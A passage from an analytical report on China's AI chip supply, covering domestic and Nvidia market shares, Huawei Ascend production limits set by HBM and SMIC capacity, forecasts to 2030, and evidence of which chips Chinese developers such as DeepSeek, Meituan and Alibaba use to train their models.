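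Chinese designers would have supplied only 28 percent of total memory bandwidth even if every Nvidia card was an H20. The example assumes 4 terabytes a second for an H20, 3.35 for an H100, 8 for a B200, 3.2 for a 910C and 1.6 for every other Chinese card.

| Assumed mix of Nvidia cards in 2025 | Domestic share of cards | Domestic share of H100e | Domestic share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
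| All H20s | 41% | 70% | 28% |
| One-quarter H100s, the rest H20s | 41% | 50% | 28% |
| One-quarter B200s, the rest H20s | 41% | 35% | 24% |

These results also depend on the assumptions about the smaller Chinese designers. If their cards were half as fast as assumed, the domestic share of H100e would fall from 70 to 66 percent in the first case and from 50 to 45 percent in the second.

A company that used H20s mainly to generate answers would need more Chinese cards to replace them than the H100e figures indicate, because that work depends mostly on bandwidth.

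The assumption that all of Nvidia's cards were H20s is doubtful. Nvidia earned $4.6 billion from H20s in the spring of 2025, which would amount to only 460,000 cards at $10,000 each, about what Chinese buyers paid for the older A800 in 2023. IDC's half-year figures also imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million cards in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 1 million for the second half, when it was selling few if any H20s in China.

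Many of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were probably weaker data center or workstation models, which use ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. If half of Nvidia's cards were as fast as an H20 but had only 1 terabyte a second of bandwidth, the domestic share of bandwidth would be 37 percent.

### When the share rises because supply shrinks

TrendForce's two forecasts for 2026 show how a share can rise without any increase in domestic output. In December 2025 it expected the Chinese high-end market to grow by more than 60 percent, with domestic suppliers taking about half. By August 2026 it expected domestic shipments to grow by more than 83 percent and to make up nearly 90 percent of the market. Setting the 2025 market at 100 makes the two forecasts comparable:

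| | 2025 | 2026, forecast in December 2025 | 2026, forecast in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 45 | 80 | 82 |
| Foreign chips | 55 | 80 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | 91 |
| Domestic share | 45% | 50% | 90% |

TrendForce raised its forecast of the domestic share from 50 to 90 percent because it now expected almost no foreign chips to arrive. Its forecast of domestic supply barely changed, so the forecast total fell by more than 40 percent, to below the 2025 level. These calculations assume that TrendForce used the same definitions and 2025 estimate in both forecasts. Its percentages are rounded, but rounding can't explain such a large change in foreign supply.

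IDC's figures imply that total shipments in the first half of 2026 were about 5 percent higher than a year earlier, with Nvidia shipping about 530,000 fewer cards and all other suppliers together shipping about 640,000 more. IDC expects the market to grow by 19 percent over the full year. If IDC is right, domestic cards are replacing Nvidia's in number, whereas TrendForce's figures imply that they are replacing only some of them.

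However, more cards do not necessarily mean more capacity for every use. If the 530,000 missing Nvidia cards were H20s, their combined memory bandwidth would have been about 2.1 million terabytes a second. Even if all 640,000 additional cards were 910Cs, they would provide slightly less, about 2.0 million.

Other signs suggest that supply is limiting Chinese sales. Rui Ma, founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, said in June 2026 that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply, according to ABC News. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, a number Tom's Hardware expected to fall short of demand.

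If Huawei's $12 billion in revenue is half of the Chinese AI chip market by value, the whole market is worth about $24 billion, but Huang has put it at $50 billion. The gap is only suggestive, because Nvidia had an interest in making its lost business look large and Bernstein may not have measured market share by value. Still, Huawei's share could be much smaller if the market were open.

A rising domestic share is better evidence of substitution when domestic shipments and the total are both growing. By that standard, IDC's count for early 2026 is fairly good evidence that Chinese designers can supply large numbers of chips and find customers for them. Nine of the 11 Chinese companies that IDC tracks increased their shipments, so the growth was not limited to Huawei. The count does not show whether those customers would have bought Nvidia's chips if both governments had allowed it, or how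 much of each "domestic" card was made in foreign factories.

It also doesn't show what customers use the chips for. Much of the growth was in accelerators other than graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia makes and that developers most often use for training. Shipments of these other accelerators rose by nearly 80 percent, to just over 1 million, and exceeded GPU shipments. They include chips designed for specific tasks such as running trained models (inference), which may account for most of the increase.

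The domestic share of annual sales also changes faster than the domestic share of chips in use. You et al. put the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. If companies bought the same number of chips every year and kept each for five years, a jump in the domestic share of sales from 40 to 90 percent would raise the domestic share of chips in use by only 10 percentage points in the first year. Chinese data centers could therefore depend on Nvidia chips for years after Nvidia's share of new sales fell close to zero.

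## How much of a Chinese AI chip is made in China

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify their makers, found TSMC logic dies and components from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reports that the memory was HBM2E. This is a generation older than the HBM3 that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, which suggests that Huawei was using up old stock.

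### The stockpiles behind the 2025 chips

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. It puts Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the chips from both years needed at most about 2.2 million dies. Even if Huawei lost a fifth of its dies in packaging, the dies from TSMC would have been enough for all of these chips.

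SMIC probably supplied some of the 910C dies. Patel and colleagues include its production in their count, and the market research firm Futurum lists both SMIC and TSMC as makers of the die in *Escape Velocity*. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks TSMC may have made nearly all of them. A teardown of a few samples can't show what share each company made.

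Chinese companies also acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, by Patel and colleagues' count. Samsung shipped 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the US announcement of HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and the deadline for full compliance. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

### Where the memory in the 2026 chips comes from

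Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available because it expects memory to run short before logic dies do. It matches each source of memory to the Ascend version that can use it, then adds up the chips. In the table, each 950 counts as 0.51 H100e, and the rest of the total works out to about 0.79 H100e per 910C.

| Version | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
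| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The 950PR figure is Huawei's reported shipment plan. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. It bases this on the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

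For the 910C, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. Huawei's chips from late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, including a 20 percent loss in packaging. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same loss. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because it assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

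The stockpiled HBM is too slow for the 950DT, which therefore depends on newer HBM, either from CXMT and its smaller competitor XMC or from smugglers.

By this model, 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or 34 percent, depend on foreign memory. Those chips provide 43 percent of the computing power, because the 910C has a higher rated speed than the 950. Of the 750,000 chips that have HBM, 68 percent use foreign HBM.

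In the model, all of Huawei's 2025 chips use foreign HBM, so a foreign share of about a third in 2026 would be a large drop. But most of this apparent progress comes from designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't use HBM. The 950PR accounts for three-quarters of the chips with Chinese memory, and Huawei accepted half the bandwidth of the 910C for it.

The foreign share depends on the timing of CXMT's expansion. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its estimated yearly HBM capacity only in December, and that a finished chip takes five months from the start of its wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many dies at once. These assumptions cut the number of chips that can be made with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters. Without them, Huawei could make about 960,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and the foreign share of all its chips would fall to 23 percent. If Huawei instead made only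 half the planned 950PRs, the foreign share would rise to 45 percent.

The total of 880,000 H100e is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Without any foreign memory, Huawei would have about 500,000 H100e, or 2 percent of Nvidia's total. Counting only the chips with Chinese HBM, it would have about 121,000, or half a percent.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips agrees with Huawei's own expectation, but this adds only limited support because half of the estimate comes from Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR. An overoptimistic plan could have inflated both figures.

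### Making logic dies without extreme-ultraviolet light

Factories print circuits onto wafers with lithography machines. TSMC's most advanced processes use machines with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines in one exposure because of its short wavelength. ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, does not ship them to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This takes longer, costs more and makes defects more likely.

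Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-class process before the end of the decade. N+3 is SMIC's densest process in mass production, and its successor, N+4, should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. TSMC is likely to keep a roughly twofold lead in density throughout that period.

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's N+3 process is good enough for AI chips. Epoch AI believes SMIC uses it for the Ascend 950. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) identifies N+3 in a Huawei phone processor but argues that low yields make it unsuitable for data center chips, which are much larger. TrendForce estimates yields of around 20 percent for N+3 and N+4 and reports that many Chinese AI chip designers, including Huawei, use the older N+2 instead.

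A yield of 20 percent would be expensive but would not necessarily stop Huawei from making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the model. About 140 dies of 400 square millimeters fit on a standard wafer, so SMIC would get 28 good dies from each. The chips need 2.14 million dies, or about 2.7 million to allow for packaging losses, so SMIC would have to process about 8,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively put its total capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027.

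But Huawei can't count on all of that capacity, because phone chips and other designers' AI chips need it too. It is also unclear how much of that capacity can run N+3. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says SMIC is expanding slowly, largely because it struggles to obtain advanced tools.

The limits at SMIC may explain why the Ascend 950 is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire thinks the decline may be a sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. But smaller dies can increase total output. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, one wafer would yield about seven 910Cs or 25 950s before packaging losses, and the 950s together would have more than twice the computing power of the 910Cs.

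### CXMT's memory and the packaging step

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM memory dies. The manufacturer thins them, etches holes through the silicon, fills the holes with copper and stacks the dies so that signals can travel vertically. A fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. CXMT has started making HBM3, but only a fifth of the output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Raising that share to three-fifths would triple its supply of HBM without processing more wafers.

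CXMT is also allocating more wafers to HBM. Estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI uses, put the allocation at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected Washington to put it on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still buy leading equipment from Japan for etching the vertical holes, and they think older machines can replace some restricted bonding tools at little extra cost.

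HBM remained scarce in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were in short supply.

The shortage has not limited Huawei as much as Patel and colleagues predicted. In September 2025 they forecast that Huawei would make only about 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale. Epoch AI's estimate is five times higher, and half of that total is 950PRs with LPDDR. The rest of the difference comes mostly from the HBM stockpile, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025.

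Packaging could become another limit. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, considers the country a leader in assembling, testing and packaging chips. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China as severely constrained in its access to CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting logic and HBM on an interposer. Both assessments can be true because CoWoS requires much finer wiring than ordinary packaging. It also combines several expensive dies, and one bad connection can waste them all. If packaging or logic dies ran short before memory did, Epoch AI's production forecasts would be upper bounds.

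### Why some estimates are higher

Some of the variation comes from counting dies as chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, which would make up to 800,000 chips at two dies per chip.

Other high figures are hypothetical, used to test what would happen if Huawei did unexpectedly well. McGuire's main scenario has Huawei making 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Even if both numbers are doubled, he finds that Huawei produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia increases both the number and the speed of its chips.

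Removing the memory limit makes a much greater difference. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC's advanced factories could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had enough HBM, equivalent to about 4 million H100e, or 17 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia. The calculation assumes that all of China's most advanced logic capacity goes to these chips, so it is an estimate of what HBM controls could be preventing, not a forecast of Huawei's output.

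Futurum is more optimistic about Chinese self-sufficiency. It expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and for memory comparable to HBM4, the generation after HBM3, in 2028. It bases this partly on Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI processors, which rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. But during those years Huawei was selling chips with TSMC dies and South Korean memory, so the revenue is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make. The $4.73 billion figure is also hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's report of $7.5 billion for all of 2025, since it would leave less than $3 billion for the first nine months.

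Other Chinese companies also produce AI chips. Cambricon, for example, aims to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But it relies on the same SMIC factories as Huawei and also needs memory, so some of its growth may reduce Huawei's output.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI bases its forecasts for 2027 and 2028 on Chinese HBM alone, leaving out smuggled memory and chips such as the 950PR. On this basis Huawei reaches about 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the gap is more than 20 times. It has two components:

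Gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is nearly 200 times. In 2028 those factors are 11 and 9, and the total gap is about 100 times. CXMT's expansion closes most of the difference in memory, but Nvidia's faster chips offset much of the gain. The factor of 9 depends on a guess about how much memory Nvidia will put in its 2028 chips.

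The forecast looks better for Huawei on memory bandwidth, where the gap falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028.

Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's output, but not close to Nvidia's. In one scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as domestic suppliers can provide. Its output rises to the equivalent of about 11 million Nvidia H100 chips, only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

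Epoch AI has made only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that China can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and devotes 30 percent of them to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's forecast output for 2028. The calculation uses guessed specifications for the Ascend 980, a chip that Huawei has not yet described. Even so, it implies more than tenfold growth in two years, so a forecast that ends in 2028 could be a misleading guide to Chinese capacity in the following decade.

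### Larger systems and stacked logic

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, each twice as fast as the chip before it. Epoch AI estimates that the 970 would roughly match a chip Nvidia introduced in late 2024. SMIC's processes can't provide most of the planned increase in speed. If N+4 increases density by 20 percent and the design is otherwise similar, the 970 would need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon as the 950 to be four times as fast. Huawei would have to use larger dies or fit more of them into each package. Each chip would then use more of SMIC's capacity, so logic dies could become scarce just as the HBM shortage eases.

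Huawei also tries to compensate for weaker chips by linking more of them. The Straits Times reports that clusters of up to 100,000 chips will soon be possible. In Huawei's planned 8,192-chip system, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a group, and another layer of switches connects eight groups. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but data for distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei advertises how much data each chip can send into the network but has not published the figures needed to judge how well data moves across the whole system.

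Larger systems do not relieve the shortage of chips. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 systems of 8,192 chips each. Larger systems may also create new foreign dependence, since Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and data center processors.

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies vertically to fit more transistors into the same area. It relies on hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on two dies without solder. A two-layer stack works only if both dies work. If 70 percent of phone-sized dies are good, about half of the stacks will work. At the same defect rate, only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimeter dies would work. Heat is also harder to remove from a large AI chip.

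Huawei is therefore starting with phone processors and plans to introduce the first folded Ascend in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack logic on a much denser process in 2028. China does have some advantages. One of its memory companies already uses hybrid bonding, and American controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding and aligning dies, but they do cover tools for depositing metal in the vertical connections, which become more important with three or more layers.

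### Signs to watch upstream

| Indicator | How outsiders track it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of dies and memory | Laboratories open finished chips | A few samples may not represent total production |
| HBM output | Analysts estimate wafers and yields, and check suppliers' revenue for signs of smuggling | Many wafers may become unusable stacks |
| Advanced wafer capacity | Analysts follow factory construction and equipment purchases | Phone chips use the same capacity |
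| Imports of chipmaking tools | Customs records and toolmakers' revenue by country | Companies stockpile, and shipments pass through third countries |
| Domestic share of tools | Chinese toolmakers' sales compared with imports | A high share by value can hide one foreign machine that nobody in China can replace |

Teardowns provide the most direct evidence of where a chip's parts were made. If Huawei's claims about the 950 are correct, a teardown should find SMIC dies and Chinese memory. Finding South Korean HBM in many 950DTs would suggest that more HBM is smuggled than Epoch AI assumes.

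Imports of chipmaking tools are harder to interpret. Patel and colleagues write that when the United States adds an export control, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of tools. Imports then fall once the tools have arrived, even if no Chinese toolmaker has replaced the foreign supplier. A decline is better evidence of substitution if it continues after the stockpile is used up and Chinese factories are still expanding.

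Equipment purchases can also show investment before any chips are made. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest buyer after buying almost none in 2022. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI considers this a noisy sign of Chinese interest in stacked chips.

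Chinese toolmakers have advanced unevenly. Naura introduced a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, but Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that no factory has deployed the 28 nm lithography machine that China's SMEE announced in 2023. He also reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. A new Chinese factory could buy most of its equipment from Chinese suppliers and still need ASML's machines to operate.

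### Exposure to a supply shock

China's dependence extends well beyond AI chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. It based the estimate on input-output tables, which record purchases between industries, and used them to model a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling.

Such tables capture dependence that direct purchases miss. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 percent of its revenue on chips and another 10 percent on electronic modules, whose makers spend 30 percent of their own revenue on chips (the numbers are invented). The carmaker's total spending on chips is then 5 percent of revenue, counting those inside the modules. The standard calculation extends this to every stage of production:

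Total requirements = (I − A)⁻¹

A is a table of what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output, and I is the identity matrix. The OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* maps dependence between countries with data that separate semiconductors from the rest of the electronics industry. Without that separation, a country that buys finished computers could look as dependent on chips as one that assembles them.

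The ratio of 2.7 is only a relative measure, so the United States could still suffer badly. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). That total includes losses unrelated to chips.

Because the ratio covers all semiconductors, it may change little as Chinese companies replace Nvidia's AI chips. China could reduce its exposure considerably by making more of the ordinary chips for cars and appliances, even if its AI chip designers were still short of HBM.

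## Which chips Chinese developers train and run their models on

Sales figures show that Chinese companies buy domestic chips, but a company can buy chips to satisfy officials, hold them in reserve or use them only for light work. Training a large model on domestic chips is stronger evidence that a developer relies on them, because training occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a failed run wastes that time and delays the developer's next release. A developer that takes this risk either trusts the chips or cannot get enough foreign ones.

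### Levels of evidence

News reports often say that a company "trained" a model on domestic chips without saying which stage of training they mean. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), demands the most from the hardware. Post-training then improves the model, either by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning now spends most of its time generating answers, which is inference. A chip that is poor at pre-training can therefore still do much of the post-training.

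The levels below run from the weakest evidence of substitution to the strongest.

| Level | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The model works on domestic chips | Few customers may use that version |
| Serving | Domestic chips answer most users' requests | Nvidia chips may still do all the training |
| Post-training | Domestic chips can update a large model's weights | The run may be short and start from a model pre-trained on Nvidia chips |
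| Pre-training | Chips, links and software can handle the heaviest work | The developer may have had no foreign chips to use |
| Free choice | The developer keeps using domestic chips when it can get foreign ones | Subsidies or fear of future controls may explain the choice |

Until recently, few Chinese developers trained their models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

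### What it costs to leave CUDA

Developers using Nvidia chips rarely have to program the hardware directly. CUDA lets specialists write kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, and Nvidia supplies libraries of ready-made ones. The cuDNN library handles common neural network operations, and NCCL moves data between chips. PyTorch and other popular tools for building models call these libraries automatically.

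CANN has to replace all of this for Huawei's chips. Huawei introduced CANN in 2019, twelve years after CUDA, and has its own counterpart to NCCL. In 2025 developers still complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code.

Developers can avoid some of this work by writing kernels in TileLang, a programming language that supports chips from several manufacturers. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Huawei adapted TileLang to a system of 128 Ascend 950s, though it concludes that they have not displaced CUDA. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes using handwritten CUDA kernels as the standard for checking TileLang versions, in some cases until the outputs matched bit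 for bit.

Differences in number formats also make it harder to switch chips. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format whose values are closely spaced near zero and more widely spaced farther away. Huawei's 910C does not support FP8 directly, so DeepSeek has converted models to INT8, whose values are evenly spaced, to run them on that chip. Converting a finished model is easier than converting one during training, when the values keep changing. The Ascend 950 supports FP8, so FP8 models do not need this conversion to run on it.

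An even shorter number format can cause similar trouble on other hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller version of V4 on older AMD chips that have no circuits for 4-bit numbers. The software had to unpack many of the model's weights as it ran, which added work to every step.

A chip also needs an efficient kernel for each operation in the model. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured how Huawei's 910C handled post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. The chip's matrix unit was busy more than 90 percent of the time during matrix multiplication. The chip did much worse on sparse attention, which saves work by using only selected parts of a long text. Finding and fetching those parts left the arithmetic units mostly idle. The sparse-attention kernels took about a quarter of all computing time,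 more than the two main types of matrix multiplication combined.

Moving data between chips took even longer, at 52 percent of total kernel time. Most of that went to combining partial results and passing them from one group of layers to the next. V4-Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. This expert traffic took less than 8 percent of the total, which may be because the chips can transfer the data while they compute. By DeepSeek's calculations, each gigabyte per second of link speed lets the transfers keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations a second. At 400 gigabytes a second, they can keep up with more operations than a 910C can perform.

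Engineers summarize these losses as utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. The Shenzhen team achieved 11.67 percent with publicly available code and 34.22 percent after redistributing the work and rewriting the slowest kernels, so the same training would take about a third as many chip-hours. Huawei has reported about 30 percent for Pangu Ultra, a model it trained on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Specialists tuned both systems extensively, and a developer without that expertise could do much worse.

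Larger clusters lose a greater share of their time to chip failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chip fails once every five years on average and each failure stops the whole cluster for 15 minutes. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days and lose less than 1 percent of its time. A cluster of 50,000 chips would have 27 failures a day and lose almost 29 percent. A successful run on 1,000 chips is therefore weak evidence that the same chips can support frontier pre-training.

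Utilization and failures together determine how long a run takes:

Training time = C / (N × P × U × G)

- C is the number of operations the run requires, roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token.
- N is the number of chips.
- P is the peak speed of each chip.
- U is utilization.
- G is the share of time in which the cluster makes progress, after failures and restarts.

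Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but trains models eight to ten times as fast. They attribute the additional factor of 1.6 to 2 to the Huawei chip's lower utilization and reliability. For inference, they put the GB300's advantage at only about threefold. These estimates are modeled, since nobody has published matching large training runs on the two chips.

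### What the main developers have disclosed

| Model | Developer's own statements | Reports from others | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Optimized for Ascend | Ascend chips did some of the training | Running, with serving and post-training plausible |
| DeepSeek V5 | No confirmation | Pre-training on Ascend, planned or underway | Pre-training, if the reports are right |
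| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Improved through post-training | Nothing specific about its chips | Unknown |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | Trained on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators | Analysts find the claim feasible | Pre-training, without independent confirmation |
| Alibaba's next Qwen | In training on T-Head chips | No further detail on the stage | Training of an unspecified kind |

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done part of the training, but Huawei's statement did not specify a stage. The V4 technical report says that DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping communication and computation on Nvidia and Huawei chips, and that the method sped up ordinary inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times. DeepSeek released only the CUDA version of that code. The report's description of the training framework mentions "GPU memory" but does not name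 the chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript of the meeting. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that this many chips could realistically process 11 trillion to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, compared with demand of 3 trillion to 10 trillion from DeepSeek's paying customers. The chips could plausibly handle that demand and much of the post-training. But the estimate excludes DeepSeek's free chatbot and does not show how the company actually uses the chips.

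A team other than DeepSeek's has post-trained V4 on Ascend chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had been used to update all of V4-Pro's weights, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* probably describes the same project. The team specialized the model for problems such as scheduling and transport planning, and the model's average score on four tests rose from 70 to 77 percent. This is good evidence that the 910C can be used to post-train a very large model, but it does not show which chips DeepSeek originally used to create the model. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training despite their success in inference.

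DeepSeek's V5 would be a much more important case. On November 3, 2026, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek planned to train the model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Russian article *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) specifies pre-training on the Ascend 950. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes a move to full training in 2027. Later in November, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times instead said that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend, also citing unnamed people.

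DeepSeek did not respond to the *Journal*'s request for comment. The accounts may be compatible if preliminary runs have begun and the main run is due in 2027. Several of the articles repeat earlier reporting, so their number adds little to their credibility.

Meituan, a delivery company, has made the strongest claim to have trained a finished model on Chinese chips. It says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without having to return to an earlier saved version. It did not name the chip but said each one had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that Meituan probably used Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar, because newer Ascend chips have more than 80 gigabytes.

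The training-time formula gives a rough check on Meituan's claim. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so training it took about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips were 910Bs, each had a peak speed of 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 30 percent utilization, 50,000 of them would need 21 days without interruption, or 28 to 52 days if they made progress 40 to 75 percent of the time. With the same interruptions and the 11.67 percent utilization that the Shenzhen team started with, the run would take 71 to 133 days.

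Even the slowest of these runs is feasible, so the arithmetic is consistent with Meituan's claim. But the company has not disclosed the run's duration, utilization or failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell how efficiently the chips worked. LongCat's performance is also well below the frontier. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham place it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models.

If Meituan did use 910Bs, the run would show what Chinese-designed chips can do, but it would show much less about what Chinese factories can make, because TSMC made many of Huawei's Ascend dies.

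Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on November 19 that the company was training its next-generation Qwen model on T-Head chips, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). In his prepared remarks, published in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型* (2026), Wu also said that Alibaba's Model Studio service runs models on domestic chips. He did not specify the number of chips, the stage of training, or whether Nvidia chips were also being used.

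It is unclear which model he meant. Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max three days earlier, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026), so he may have meant its successor. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres* reports that Alibaba expects the Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series to have 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. T-Head's V900, the chip Alibaba advertises for training at that scale, does not enter mass production until early 2027, so any large training run in November probably used the M890 or older chips.

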